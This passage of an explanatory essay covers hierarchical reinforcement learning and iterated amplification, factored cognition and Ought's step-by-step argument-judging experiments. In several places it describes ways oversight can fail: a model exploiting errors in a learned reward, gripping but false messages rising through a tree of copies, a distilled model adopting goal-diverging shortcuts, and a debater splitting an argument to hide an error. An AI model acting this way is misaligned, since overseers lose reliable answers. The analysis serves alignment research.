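Starting from guesses of 0 and 0 in the maze, the first round produces the nearest-door policy, but also the correct path from each door to the goal. The second round therefore uses $-2$ and $-6$, and Exit chooses correctly. One correction is enough because the robot never returns to the left room, so the value of a door does not depend on how the robot does Exit. When the subtasks affect each other in both directions, each correction can make others necessary. Dietterich reports that Dean and Lin proved that the process eventually reaches a hierarchically optimal policy. But every round solves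 the whole hierarchy again, and this can take as long as solving the undivided task.

A subtask can also learn only part of what it needs and get the rest from the levels above it. *A compact, hierarchical Q-function decomposition* (2012) starts from a scheme with a third term, for the reward the agent will collect after the current subtask ends. This term is hard to learn because it can depend on anything outside the subtask. The paper replaces it with exit distributions, which give the probability of each possible ending after each choice, and proves that these and the other two terms are enough to act optimally. In the maze, Exit then has to learn only which door each route leads to, and the levels above supply the reward that follows each door. Exit distributions are often simple, and here each route leads to one door with certainty.

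### Why designers accept the loss

Dietterich recommended aiming for recursively optimal policies even though he knew they can be much worse than hierarchically optimal ones. He preferred them because their subtasks are context-free, meaning the agent can learn them without knowing what they are for. If Exit has to choose the right door, its policy depends on where the goal is, and the agent has to learn a separate policy for each goal position. If both doors have a pseudo-reward of 0, the policy depends only on the robot's position, so the agent can learn Exit once and use it in any task that involves leaving that room.

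A variation on the maze lets us quantify this loss. The goal is near the upper door half the time and near the lower door the other half. It is always 2 moves from the nearer door and 6 from the other. The robot is again 2 moves from the lower door and 4 from the upper.

| | Goal near upper door | Goal near lower door | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the nearest door | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Always the upper door | 6 | 10 | 8 |
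| The right door each time | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Among policies that ignore the goal's position, choosing the nearest door is best here, but it takes one more move on average than the best policy that uses the position. Correcting the exit values would not remove that extra move. Dietterich suggests updating pseudo-rewards during learning, but when a subtask does not distinguish two situations, the update has to average over them. Both doors then get a value of $-4$, and the robot still chooses the nearest. Better scoring cannot help a subtask that lacks the information needed for the right choice, and the same limit applies to workers in Ought's isolated workspaces.

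Letting subtasks ignore irrelevant parts of the state can greatly reduce the number of values a learner stores. In the taxi task, an undivided learner stores 3,000 values. The MAXQ hierarchy needs 14,000 if every subtask uses the complete state, but only 632 if each ignores what is irrelevant to it. In another navigation task, Dietterich found that MAXQ learned much more slowly than an undivided learner when subtasks used the complete state, and about three times as fast when they did not. MAXQ's final policy was slightly worse than the undivided learner's, by about one move on average even under the best way of executing it. The speedup came from letting subtasks ignore their context, which is also why they cannot choose what is best for the whole.

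Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2012), in *Policy-contingent abstraction for robust robot control*, made the same choice for Pearl, a robot that reminded nursing home residents about appointments and guided them to physiotherapy. Some of its subtasks had several possible endings, so the loss could occur, but they called it "a small price to pay" for a method that could handle the problem at all. Their planner took 18 minutes, while an exact planner completed two iterations in 24 hours and would probably have needed years. In two days of tests, all six residents completed the planned scenario. However, they compared their controller only with other approximate ones, so the experiments do not show how large the loss was.

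In a deep hierarchy, small losses could also multiply from level to level. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the loss grows only linearly with the number of levels if the simplifications and subtasks that make up the hierarchy meet certain conditions. Ten levels would then lose about ten times as much as one. This is reassuring if each level loses little, but the proof does not guarantee that.

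### When doing each part well is enough

Dietterich explains that earlier researchers had overlooked the gap because they worked with subtasks that had a single terminal state. Junges and Spaan (2022), in *Abstraction-Refinement for Hierarchical Probabilistic Models*, turn this observation into a general condition. They consider tasks made up of separate regions of states, each with one entrance, where the aim is to maximize expected total reward. If every region either leads to only one next state or offers no choices, the best policy for each region is also part of a best policy for the whole.

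The second requirement is trivial because the agent has no choices to get wrong. The first follows from the equation for $Q$. If a subtask can end in only one state, the completion term is the same however the agent does the subtask, so it cancels when the agent compares two ways of doing it, and only the subtask's own reward remains. This argument assumes that all rewards count equally. If later rewards count for less, a slow subtask reduces the value of everything after it, and the completion term varies even with only one possible end state.

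When the condition holds, one can analyse the parts separately and combine the results. Junges and Spaan consider sending a token repeatedly over an unreliable channel. One transmission takes between 2.56 and 6.25 time units on average, depending on channel quality, so three take between 7.68 and 18.75. Treating good and bad channels separately narrows the range to between 10.12 and 14.25, and the exact answer is about 12.3. Bounds on the parts give reliable bounds on the whole, and more work on the parts tightens the bounds on the whole.

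The condition extends to subtasks that can end in either success or failure. If the whole task needs every subtask to succeed, the best policy for each one is often to make success as likely as possible. This requires success to be a single state. If a robot can successfully inspect a room and finish with either a full or an empty battery, and it has more rooms to inspect, these are different endings and the problem of the two doors returns.

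Junges and Spaan call their assumption restrictive, and it is even more restrictive for the tasks in factored cognition. A subtask that ends only when someone has found the correct capacity of one transit interchange has a single exit, because there is only one correct value. An estimate of maintenance costs can come out at many different figures, with different caveats. Each of these answers is a separate exit, because whoever combines the estimates will respond differently to it, and the person making the estimate would need to know what each answer is worth to the rest of the task.

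### Committing to a subtask

So far the agent has finished each subtask before choosing the next. In an unpredictable world, this commitment causes a further loss, because a subtask chosen correctly at the start can become the wrong one halfway through. In *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Jing (2026) distinguish between the loss from executing a learned policy with this commitment and the loss from having learned the policy with it.

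In one example, a robot can reach a goal through a left or a right corridor. It repeatedly picks a waypoint five moves away and takes the shortest path there, so it does every subtask perfectly. At one spot in the left corridor, the robot has an even chance of jumping two squares ahead. At a spot in the right corridor, one move from the start, it has an even chance of jumping to the far end.

A robot that commits to its waypoints gains nothing from these jumps, because if it lands beyond its waypoint, it turns round and walks back. The left route therefore always takes 12 moves and the right route 14, so a robot trained under commitment learns to go left. If the same robot may pick a new waypoint after every move, it still goes left, but it keeps the ground it gains from a jump and needs 11 moves on average. A robot trained with this freedom goes right and needs 8 moves on average. If the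 jump does not happen, it steps off the spot and back on until it does.

| Average number of moves | Finishes each subtask | Chooses again after every move |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to finish each subtask | 12 | 11 |
| Trained to choose again | 14 | 8 |

The robot takes 4 more moves in the 12-move case than in the 8-move case, 1 because it commits to subtasks when it acts and 3 because it learned its choices under commitment. In the remaining entry, the better-trained policy has to finish every subtask and takes 14 moves, the most of any entry. Subtask quality is the same throughout, so no subgoal score could reveal these differences.

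If a policy is optimal for the way it was trained, Liu and Jing prove that choosing a subtask again at every step is at least as good as committing to one, provided that the hierarchy has only two levels or the top level can directly call every subtask that lower levels can. Otherwise, intermediate subtasks may pursue different rewards from the task above them, and interrupting them can make the overall result worse. An orchestrator whose subagents create their own subagents has more than two levels, so the proof applies only if the orchestrator can directly call every subtask that the levels below it can.

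Experiments with learned policies show both kinds of loss. In a simulated four-room building where each move had a one-in-three chance of going astray, agents with eight learned subtasks took 28.9 steps on average when they finished each subtask before choosing another, and 23.4 when they chose again at every step. Agents trained for choosing again took 16.8, but this training also changed how they did the subtasks, so that figure does not isolate the effect of how they chose among them. For a simulated four-legged robot in an environment with random disturbances, choosing again raised the success rate from 49.1% to 72.1% without retraining. In the ordinary version of the task, the rate rose only from 91.7% to 94.0%.

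Commitment is still useful during training. In the four-room building, agents that chose again at every step from the beginning learned less well, because finishing a subtask takes an agent to places it would rarely reach one step at a time. Liu and Jing therefore let agents finish their subtasks while they collect experience, train the policy that chooses again at every step, and drop the commitment once training is over.

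## The argument that amplification keeps the top-level goal

In Dietterich's hierarchies, an agent can do a subtask well and still harm the whole task, because the subtask has its own score. Iterated amplification in its original form gives subquestions no such scores. An answer to a subquestion is good if it matches what the overseer would have said with help, and the same overseer, with the same aims, divides the questions at every level. Supporters hope this preserves the top-level goal however often the process repeats. Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) expresses the hope that an AI system will stay aligned with its user's interests and still perform as well as the best systems if all its learned components come from this training and its other components, such as search, also preserve alignment.

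The argument works by induction on the size of the question. A person who answers a small question alone does so with their own goal in mind. If a model already answers questions of some size as well as that person would want, another round of amplification and distillation should extend this to larger questions. Each round relies on five premises:

1. Someone can divide the task into parts that are each easier than the whole.
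2. The overseer asks for the parts the goal needs and combines the answers well.
3. The model answers each subquestion about as well as the overseer would with help.
4. Errors do not grow as the tree gets deeper.
5. Distillation keeps what mattered in the team's answers.

All five have to hold for the same design. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky found that Christiano's replies dealt with some difficulties in ways that seemed to make others worse, and he could not see how to set the details so that the whole scheme worked. For example, tasks are easier to divide if each worker has a day instead of fifteen minutes, but developers then have to collect day-long records for the model to imitate.

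### Passing a problem from hand to hand

Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the 2018 amplification experiments, suggested a simple way to test with people whether hard problems can be divided. Ought tried it in the autumn of 2018, as Goldhaber and Evans (2020) describe in *Solving math problems by relay*. Players worked on problems from the website Project Euler, which require some mathematics and a short program. A simple one is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player spent ten minutes on a problem and left notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. New players then took over for ten minutes each until someone's answer passed the website's automatic check. One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes.

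The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, which is about as long as a single player would have needed. The time was unevenly spread, and 15 of the problems had no more than five players. The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on one problem. That chain probably failed because of a single faulty line of code that no player found in their ten minutes.

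One player recalled opening a ten-page document and needing the full ten minutes to read it. This player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a newcomer could do without understanding the rest of the problem. Another account came from a participant who told John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, that eventually one person would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem alone, and that it was usually the same person. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had described this outcome as plausible before anyone had played.

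Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay than alone. They did not rigorously compare relay players with solo players, and the relay players had little chance to develop strategies together. A relay also differs from a tree of workspaces, because each player inherits the entire unfinished problem, while a worker in a tree receives one subquestion and can ignore everything else.

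Programmers do much better when they receive small, self-contained jobs. In one experiment with these microtasks, a team seven times the usual size finished work 5.76 times as fast, with no significant difference in quality. But the experiment did not count the effort of preparing for this way of working. In the relay, the players had to find the self-contained jobs themselves, which seems to have been the hard part.

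### Finding a division and following one

Rafael Harth developed a formal model of this difficulty in a series of essays in 2020 and 2021. Every statement $s$ has a difficulty $d(s)$, which measures how hard it is for a particular person to verify, on a scale where that person can verify true statements of difficulty up to 1. An explanation of $s$ is a list containing statements $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and the statement that they together imply $s$. This last statement has a difficulty too. Because the list includes it, a person who doubts $s$ must doubt something on the list.

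Now let $D_0$ contain the true statements that the person can verify directly, and let each later set add the statements that the previous set can explain:

$$D_k = D_{k-1} \cup \{\, s : \text{some explanation of } s \text{ lies entirely in } D_{k-1} \,\}.$$

Harth proves that an ideal honest debater, who can search through every possible explanation, can defend a true statement to this judge exactly when the statement belongs to one of these sets. The judge only has to verify the statement where the debate ends, and never has to find an explanation.

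A worker in an HCH tree has to find the explanation without knowing the answer. Suppose only one of 10,000 candidate explanations is easy enough to use, and the worker has time to try 100 at random. The right answer belongs to $D_1$, but the worker has only a 1% chance of reaching it. Similarly, a student can easily see that there are infinitely many primes once someone has shown how to take any finite list of primes and construct a prime that is not on it. But a student who doesn't know the proof has no particular reason to ask for that construction.

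Harth also argues that people find good questions by working on a problem, because each answer improves the next question. If every answer increases a person's progress $y$ by a fraction $c$, then after $t$ questions

$$y_t = y_0 (1 + c)^t.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker in a tree starts at $y_0 = 1$, gains 10% from each excellent subanswer, and has time for 20 questions. The worker ends at about 6.7. Someone who thinks alone for years might gain only 0.01% from each question, but would reach about 22,000 after 100,000 questions. If thinking works roughly like this, some questions are too hard for a worker to answer even when every subanswer is perfect, and the induction stops at that difficulty.

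The worker could get help choosing questions by asking "what should I ask about this?" as a subquestion. Harth expects this to fail, because the best next question depends on what the worker has already understood, and the worker would have to write that down for somebody else. Shah replies that trees can be enormous. With perfect distillation, 99 rounds of amplification would approximate a tree of about $10^{30}$ workers, which is enough to try huge numbers of approaches. In the example above, 100 workers who each try a different 100 explanations are certain to find the usable one. Harth's pessimistic conclusion depends on the assumption that the tree does not use this kind of brute force.

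Another reply, which does not depend on size, is that the workers in a trained system start with experience, because $X$ keeps what it learned in earlier rounds. After thousands of similar problems, it may have learned which questions tend to be useful. This reply is plausible, but it moves the difficulty to training, which must now give the model an understanding that no single worker in the tree had time to develop.

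Wentworth objects more generally that anyone who relies on dividing problems to make AI safe has to divide nearly every problem that comes up, and a single one that people cannot divide without missing something crucial is enough to spoil the result. Some problems do divide well, as assembly lines and competitive markets show. But when a business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, Wentworth expects the two of them to write a worse contract than an owner who also knows the law. Wentworth likewise expects a product designer and an engineer to do worse together than a designer who can program. Companies have long had strong reasons to solve this problem, yet it persists.

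Amplification, however, only needs the team to do better than one copy of the model, and Christiano and colleagues point out that organisations of people often far outperform individuals. Wentworth's owner and lawyer meet this standard, because they surely write a better contract than the owner would alone. The examples are therefore consistent with each round making some progress, but they make it less likely that the progress continues up to the tasks that matter, especially if the owner's purpose, rather than a legal detail, gets lost between the two people.

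### An organisation of copies

Copies of one model might avoid the troubles of human organisations, since nobody has to manage office politics or conflicting preferences. Christiano and colleagues also note that the copies can work one after another, which suits tasks that people cannot do in parallel, and that each copy is trained only to solve the problem it receives. Wentworth thinks politics and conflicting preferences explain too little of what goes wrong in organisations, and he argued about this with Wei Dai, a computer engineer, in 2022.

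Dai pointed out that the workers in HCH, unlike those in a real bureaucracy, share the same values and have unlimited free labour to coordinate them. Economic theories of the firm assume that people have different interests. Without that assumption, most of the inefficiencies in these theories disappear, and it becomes hard to explain why large firms exist.

Wentworth had studied the same theories and drew a different lesson. Organisations struggle with credit assignment, or working out how much each person's work contributed to the result. The difference reward does this for artificial agents. Credit assignment is partly a problem of information, although economists usually treat it as one of incentives. Producers learn from prices how much others need something, and they would need to know that even if everyone had the same goal.

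Another participant in the discussion gave an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The residents spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They then switched to paying the house one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection. Although the residents trusted each other to report honestly, the charge still saved them a great deal of negotiation, because it showed each resident how much a risk affected the others.

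Dai accepted that shared values do not supply this information, but replied that an unlimited supply of workers could collect it. Dishonest reporting is a separate problem, which copies with the same values would not have. People in real organisations have reasons to exaggerate their contributions, so Dai asked how anyone could tell from such organisations that credit assignment would remain hard without those reasons. Wentworth answered that startups of about twenty people, where nearly everyone wanted the company to succeed, still had plenty of coordination problems. This is some evidence, but it comes from one person's experience, and those startups did not have unlimited labour.

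Their other disagreement was about persuasion. Suppose a worker far down the tree ignores the question, replies that whoever asked the original question urgently needs to know something, and adds a gripping argument. The worker above finds it convincing and passes it on. In a very large tree many such messages arise, and the ones people most want to pass on reach the top, whether or not they are true. No worker needs bad intentions for this to happen. Wentworth adds that people tend to play down evidence against their own answers without meaning to, and that this makes the answers more likely to be passed on.

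Shared values do not remove this selection effect, and identical workers may make it worse, because an argument that fools one copy is likely to fool the next. Testing claims against the world would help, and Wentworth agreed that experiments would make such a system much more promising. Dai's question about credit assignment remains open, since neither of them had a model showing how large the problem would be among copies. For persuasive messages, a simple calculation shows what the size of the problem depends on, and the same calculation applies to ordinary errors.

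### How errors travel up the tree

Take a tree in which every question has four subquestions and there are three levels below the root. It has $1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85$ nodes. If each node has a 1% chance of making an error, independently of the others, the chance that all 85 are right is

$$0.99^{85} \approx 0.43.$$

Language models have shown this kind of decline. *Factored cognition*, by the open research group EleutherAI, tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on nested arithmetic expressions. When the model worked step by step, its accuracy was 66% at one level of nesting, 39% at two and 17% at three, compared with 15%, 4% and 2% when it had to answer directly. Working in steps helped at every depth, and its relative advantage grew, but the answers became less reliable. The team's answers can therefore be worth learning from even when most of them are wrong.

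Voting can greatly reduce independent errors. Suppose three copies do the work of each node and the majority decides. The chance that at least two are wrong is

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003,$$

and all 85 nodes are then right about 97% of the time. Even a very large tree needs few extra votes. With ten levels below the root there are about 1.4 million nodes, and nine votes at each would make every one of them right about 98% of the time. *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks* cites a system called MAKER, which used voting among language-model samples to complete more than a million steps without an error. In that task a program could verify each step exactly. Voting is less straightforward for a question such as "what might raise maintenance costs?", because two good answers may have little in common.

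Voting also doesn't correct errors that the copies share. Suppose half of the 1% comes from questions on which all three copies make the same mistake. The chance that all 85 nodes are right is then only about 65%, and adding more votes won't raise it much. Voting makes results worse on questions that copies usually get wrong. If each copy is wrong 60% of the time and wrong copies give the same answer, a majority of three is wrong about 65% of the time.

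The same distinction matters for errors about the goal. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines a person who is helpful almost every day but has an urge to destroy the world on one day in a million. A group of copies can outvote a member who has that urge, but voting doesn't help if a situation makes every copy behave badly. Christiano treats this as a separate problem.

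So far the calculation has required every node to be right, but one wrong node need not spoil the root. On the transit line with two interchanges, for example, a modest error about the larger one changes nothing. An overseer may also notice that two answers contradict each other, or may have asked for the same fact in two ways. Let $q$ be the chance that a wrong subanswer makes the answer above it wrong, and let $e_h$ be the chance of a wrong answer at a node with $h$ levels below it. With four subquestions, a 1% error rate for each node's own work, and independent errors,

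$$e_{h+1} = 1 - 0.99\,(1 - q\,e_h)^4, \qquad e_0 = 0.01.$$

| Chance $q$ that a wrong subanswer spoils the answer above | Root wrong, three levels | Root wrong, ten levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 14% | 91% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 1.7% |

While errors are rare, their spread depends on $4q$, where $q$ is the average chance that one wrong subanswer makes the overseer's answer wrong. Errors grow from level to level if $4q$ is greater than 1 and level off near a low rate if it is less. Voting lowers the starting error rate but doesn't change $q$, so in a deep enough tree it matters less than the overseer's ability to answer correctly despite a wrong subanswer.

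Persuasive messages follow the same rule. If each worker at the bottom of an $n$-level tree starts such a message with probability $p$, and each worker above passes it on with probability $q$, the expected number that reach the root is $p\,(4q)^n$. With $p = 0.001$ and $n = 10$, the expected number is about one if workers pass on half of these messages, and about one in ten thousand if they pass on a fifth. Wentworth's worry is justified if workers pass on more than a quarter of such messages, and they may well pass on a gripping argument more often than that. The workers' good intentions help only so far as they make the messages rarer or easier to recognise.

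How often a wrong subanswer makes the answer above it wrong also depends on how the overseer divides the question. If the overseer adds up a column of figures, every error carries into the total unless it cancels with another. Asking for two candidate answers and comparing them blocks many errors but requires extra questions. Experiments on claim trees, in which a model judges an argument piece by piece, measure this effect directly.

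### What the 2018 experiments assumed

Even if errors in the tree are kept under control, the overseer still has to ask for the right things. If the city official never asks whether a transit design meets fire regulations, no copy of the model is assigned to check. An open question is a sensible safeguard, and the example decomposition by Christiano and colleagues includes a search for any risks or possible problems with each design. But the copies learned to answer as the official would with help, so they may overlook the same things the official does.

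Christiano and colleagues also say that where no external measure of quality exists, the decomposition can define the task. In one sense, the overseer then cannot ask for the wrong parts. But the top-level goal is what the official wants for the city, and the official's way of dividing a question can miss some of it. If the decomposition defines success, nothing inside the training process can reveal what was missed.

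The first experiments set this issue aside. OpenAI explained at the time that an actual human training signal would introduce complications, and left it for later. Christiano and colleagues wrote an algorithm to play the overseer in five tasks, each with a large body of data and questions about it:

| Task | Example of a question | How the algorithm divides it | Calls to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
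| Permutation powers | Where does an item end up after 10 shuffles of the same kind? | Ask about 5 shuffles, then about 5 more from there | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of $x$? | Look up its definition, $f(y,z)$, and ask for $y$ and $z$ | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of points containing $x$? | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
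| Shortest path | How far is it from $x$ to $y$? | Ask for the first step, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of $f$ over all inputs that match a pattern? | Split the pattern into two narrower ones and add the results | 10,000 |

On all five tasks, $X$ did almost as well as a model that learned from correct answers, with at worst a modest slowdown and about twice the computation per question. That model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the algorithm per task, because learning to divide a question is much easier than learning to answer it. If the same ratio held for people, a developer could afford to pay them to divide questions but not to answer them.

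In the shuffling task, the value of one subanswer depends on another. To find where an item goes after ten shuffles, the overseer asks where it is after five, and then where an item at that position goes after five more. If the first answer is wrong, the second question is about the wrong item. Improving the second answer then usually contributes nothing to the final answer, although anyone who marked the two subanswers separately would see an improvement.

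The shortest-path algorithm has some protection against bad answers. To find the first step from $x$ towards $y$, it compares the model's suggestion with a second candidate, which is either another suggestion from the model or a random neighbour of $x$. It checks that each candidate is next to $x$. If both are, it queries the distance from each to $y$ and picks the closer one. This lets the team improve on suggestions that start out little better than guesses. The algorithm can also return a question mark instead of a number when the answers it receives are inconsistent.

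The experiments approximately support the premise that a model can answer subquestions as well as its assisted overseer. In the shuffling task, $X$ was always somewhat less accurate than the team it was imitating. The team was slightly less accurate on questions at each level than $X$ was on questions one level shallower, because the team needed several correct subanswers at once. These gaps stayed small enough for learning to continue up to the hardest questions, which asked about as many as 63 shuffles.

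Christiano and colleagues list four simplifications, including the following three. First, an algorithm divided the tasks in place of people, who divide them in messier ways that a model might not be able to learn. Second, a program could compute the answers to all five tasks, unlike the tasks that amplification is meant for. Third, $X$ learned by copying answers, although they expect many important applications to learn a reward from the team's answers and then train $X$ to maximise it. Using a learned reward changes the argument a good deal, because the model can exploit errors in the reward.

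The fourth simplification concerns the choice of training questions. $X$ can only be a good assistant if its training covers the questions people care about and all the subquestions that arise along the way. In the experiments, the researchers could arrange this coverage in advance. In a real transit review, a subquestion about crowding at one interchange after a football match might come up once, deep in the tree, and $X$ might answer it badly even if its average accuracy was excellent. Developers can train on subquestions collected from the tree itself, but they have to keep collecting them because the subquestions change as $X$'s answers improve.

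### What the trained model keeps

Distillation discards the tree, so $X$'s training doesn't require it to follow the overseer's steps. Christiano and colleagues consider this important. Their decompositions were inefficient for all five tasks when used directly as recursive programs, and they expect that considering the whole problem at once can be much more efficient for interesting problems. $X$ may therefore learn shortcuts that were not used anywhere in the tree.

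The inductive argument holds only if those shortcuts serve the same goal. Suppose a team rates a hundred transit designs by cost, reliability and the number of riders they serve, and the designs with many short routes happen to score best. $X$ could learn to reproduce every rating by counting short routes. It would then approve a later design whose many short routes all run through empty districts, though the team would reject it. $X$ could make this mistake because the pairs of questions and answers it learned from contained the team's ratings but not the reasons for them.

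A mistake of this kind also carries over into later rounds. In the next round $X$ is the overseer's assistant, so its preference for short routes enters the team's answers, and the next version of $X$ learns from those. Go programs such as AlphaZero train in a similar loop, in which a network learns to imitate the result of a search that uses the network. But these programs also learn from whether each game was won or lost, which corrects bad habits, and amplification has no such outcome to learn from.

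Cotra therefore argues only that the trained model should stay aligned if the training is narrow enough to introduce no new behaviour. The 2018 experiments offer limited support for this. $X$'s answers closely matched the correct ones on new questions, but these were of the same kinds and sizes as the training questions, where a shortcut and the original method are most likely to agree. Finding out more requires testing whether a trained model depends on the steps it states, and trying it on cases where a likely shortcut would give a different answer.

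Developers can also keep the team available after training and compare its answers with $X$'s on new questions. This would catch the design with routes through empty districts, provided that the assistants in the team have not learned the same shortcut and somebody checks that design. In the tree with three levels below the root, rebuilding one answer takes the work of 85 nodes, or 255 with majority votes, so the overseer has to choose which answers to check.

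## Judging an argument one step at a time

In factored evaluation, an overseer who cannot check a team's answer asks for the argument behind it and gives each step to a different judge. Each judge sees one step and little else, and a fixed rule combines their judgements into a verdict on the whole argument. The method is useful only if approval of every step by separate judges is a good reason to trust the conclusion. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, published by Ought in January 2020, tested this with human judges.

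### Claims about film reviews

An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, for example, that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. Either way, the expert then built a claim tree to support it, with the main claim at the top, subclaims below it, and quotations from the review as evidence for each subclaim. A second expert read the review and added rebuttals, which also had to be quotations.

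The judges did not see the review. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Both groups also saw the rebuttals to their step. In debate, the judge usually sees the whole exchange before choosing a winner.

Ought combined the estimates by a weakest-step rule. If $e_i$ is the combined estimate for step $i$ and $t$ is a threshold, then

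$$\text{the tree passes} \;\Leftrightarrow\; \min_i e_i > t.$$

Each $e_i$ is a percentile of the judges' estimates. For example, if four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. A low percentile gives more weight to sceptical judges.

The rule makes it hard for any claim to pass, even a true one, because one failed step is enough to reject it. If judges approve 80% of sound steps, independently of one another, a true claim with four sound steps passes only $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$ of the time. Ought accepted that the rule would reject some true claims because it cared most about not approving false ones.

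In another respect the rule is lenient, because it does not combine the doubts about separate steps. With a threshold of 50%, a tree with four steps passes if each step is judged 70% likely to hold. But if the doubts are independent, the chance that all four steps hold is only about 24%.

### What the judges got right

The analysis covers 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones, and 2,722 judgements. Each tree had three versions. At depth 0 the judges saw only the main claim, at depth 1 they also saw quotations for and against it, and at depth 2 there were subclaims in between, which made 4.2 steps per tree on average. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted. (The figures for depths 0 and 1 include two further trees.)

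| | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Depth 1 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Depth 2 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

At depth 2, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, and rejected the other 14 true claims. Its precision was perfect at depth 0, but it accepted only two claims there. Without evidence, the judges were guessing, with a median estimate of 50% for both true and false claims. When they had to choose, they judged 20 of 51 correctly.

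These figures flatter the method, because Ought chose the percentile and the threshold after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to get the highest recall with a precision above 80%. The best setting at depth 2 was the 1st percentile with a threshold of 23%, so a step failed if its most sceptical judge put it below roughly 23%. Other settings did worse:

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
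|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51. The experiment did not establish that depth 2 was better than depth 1, and some judges at depth 2 had more text to read.

The results depend so much on the setting because the judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read. On average, they gave most claims, even false ones, a probability above 50%. But when each step was scored at the 25th percentile of the judges' estimates, nine trees with false claims had a step below 25%, compared with one tree with a true claim. The judges could therefore find some of the bad steps, at least in short arguments by Ought's own staff, who chose claims that suited trees of this size.

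### Why false claims passed

Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50% for its error analysis. It lists nine false claims that passed, although the precision and accuracy it reports for this setting imply eight. In eight of the nine, the judges failed to notice that evidence for part of the claim was missing. Eight had steps that were too complex, and seven had both problems.

One of these claims was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world although China had banned the film. The tree had four subclaims:

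1. The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
2. The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
3. The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The first three subclaims establish that the film is political, and the fourth that the reviewer is pleased it is spreading. But a reviewer can be pleased that a film is spreading without being pleased about its politics, and this one was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The main claim needed a fifth subclaim, that the politics were what the reviewer wanted people to see, and the judges did not notice it was missing. The second expert could not point this out, because no quotation from the review states that the tree lacks a subclaim.

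Another false claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these words can reasonably conclude that the activists are teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, and elsewhere in the review one of them turns out to be a college graduate. Ought describes this pattern with two conditional probabilities. If $S$ is the claim, $q$ the quotation and $t$ the full text, then

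$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \quad\text{but}\quad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1.$$

The odds on the claim fall from more than 3 to 2 in favour to less than 1 to 9, so the rest of the review shifts the odds against it by a factor of more than 13.5. A rebuttal had to convey this evidence in a quotation of at most 200 characters. Sometimes 300 would have been enough, but in other cases the relevant context was spread over a review of about 5,000 characters.

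An argument therefore has to meet three conditions. Its steps must be valid, meaning that each subclaim follows from the evidence cited for it. They must be sufficient, meaning that the subclaims together establish everything in the main claim, which the four about the banned film do not. And the claim must still be likely after one has read everything else, which is not true of the claim supported by the quotations about "kids" and "brats". A judge who sees one step can check whether it is valid and sufficient, so a more careful judge could have caught the error about the banned film. But even a careful judge could not have learned that the activists are adults unless the rebuttal included that information.

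The method also rejected 12 true claims at this setting. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of these rejections. In six cases, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, one reviewer praised a film by describing its heroine's daily humiliations at length, and no single sentence conveyed much about the film's quality.

### Remedies that remained untested

Ought proposed a remedy for each kind of error but had tried none of them when it published the results. The most promising would let experts write a rebuttal as a claim, with its own quotations and rebuttal. The second expert could then have claimed that the reviewer praised the film's art and not its politics, or that the activists had left school, and gathered the scattered evidence for that claim. Ought also suggested training judges better, having several people check each main claim before anyone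 builds a tree, and using larger trees with simpler steps.

Under the weakest-step rule, larger trees make judges more likely to reject a true claim. If judges approve 80% of sound steps, a true claim passes 41% of the time with four steps but only 17% with eight. To keep the rate at about 41% with eight steps, judges would have to approve almost 90% of the sound ones, so simpler steps help only if they make judges that much more reliable. In all these cases, the experts built the trees in good faith, or at least without training in deception. Judges face a harder task when a debater divides an argument so as to hide an error.

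### Language models as judges

Nobody appears to have repeated the film-review experiment with language models, but several groups have applied similar rules to mathematics and logic. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), a chain of reasoning counts as valid only if every step is valid, and the model that checks a step receives only the premises needed for that step. *QED* (2026), which describes a theorem-proving system, reports that a model tends to accept its own errors when it checks a proof in the same session in which it wrote it, which is a reason to separate the checker from the writer.

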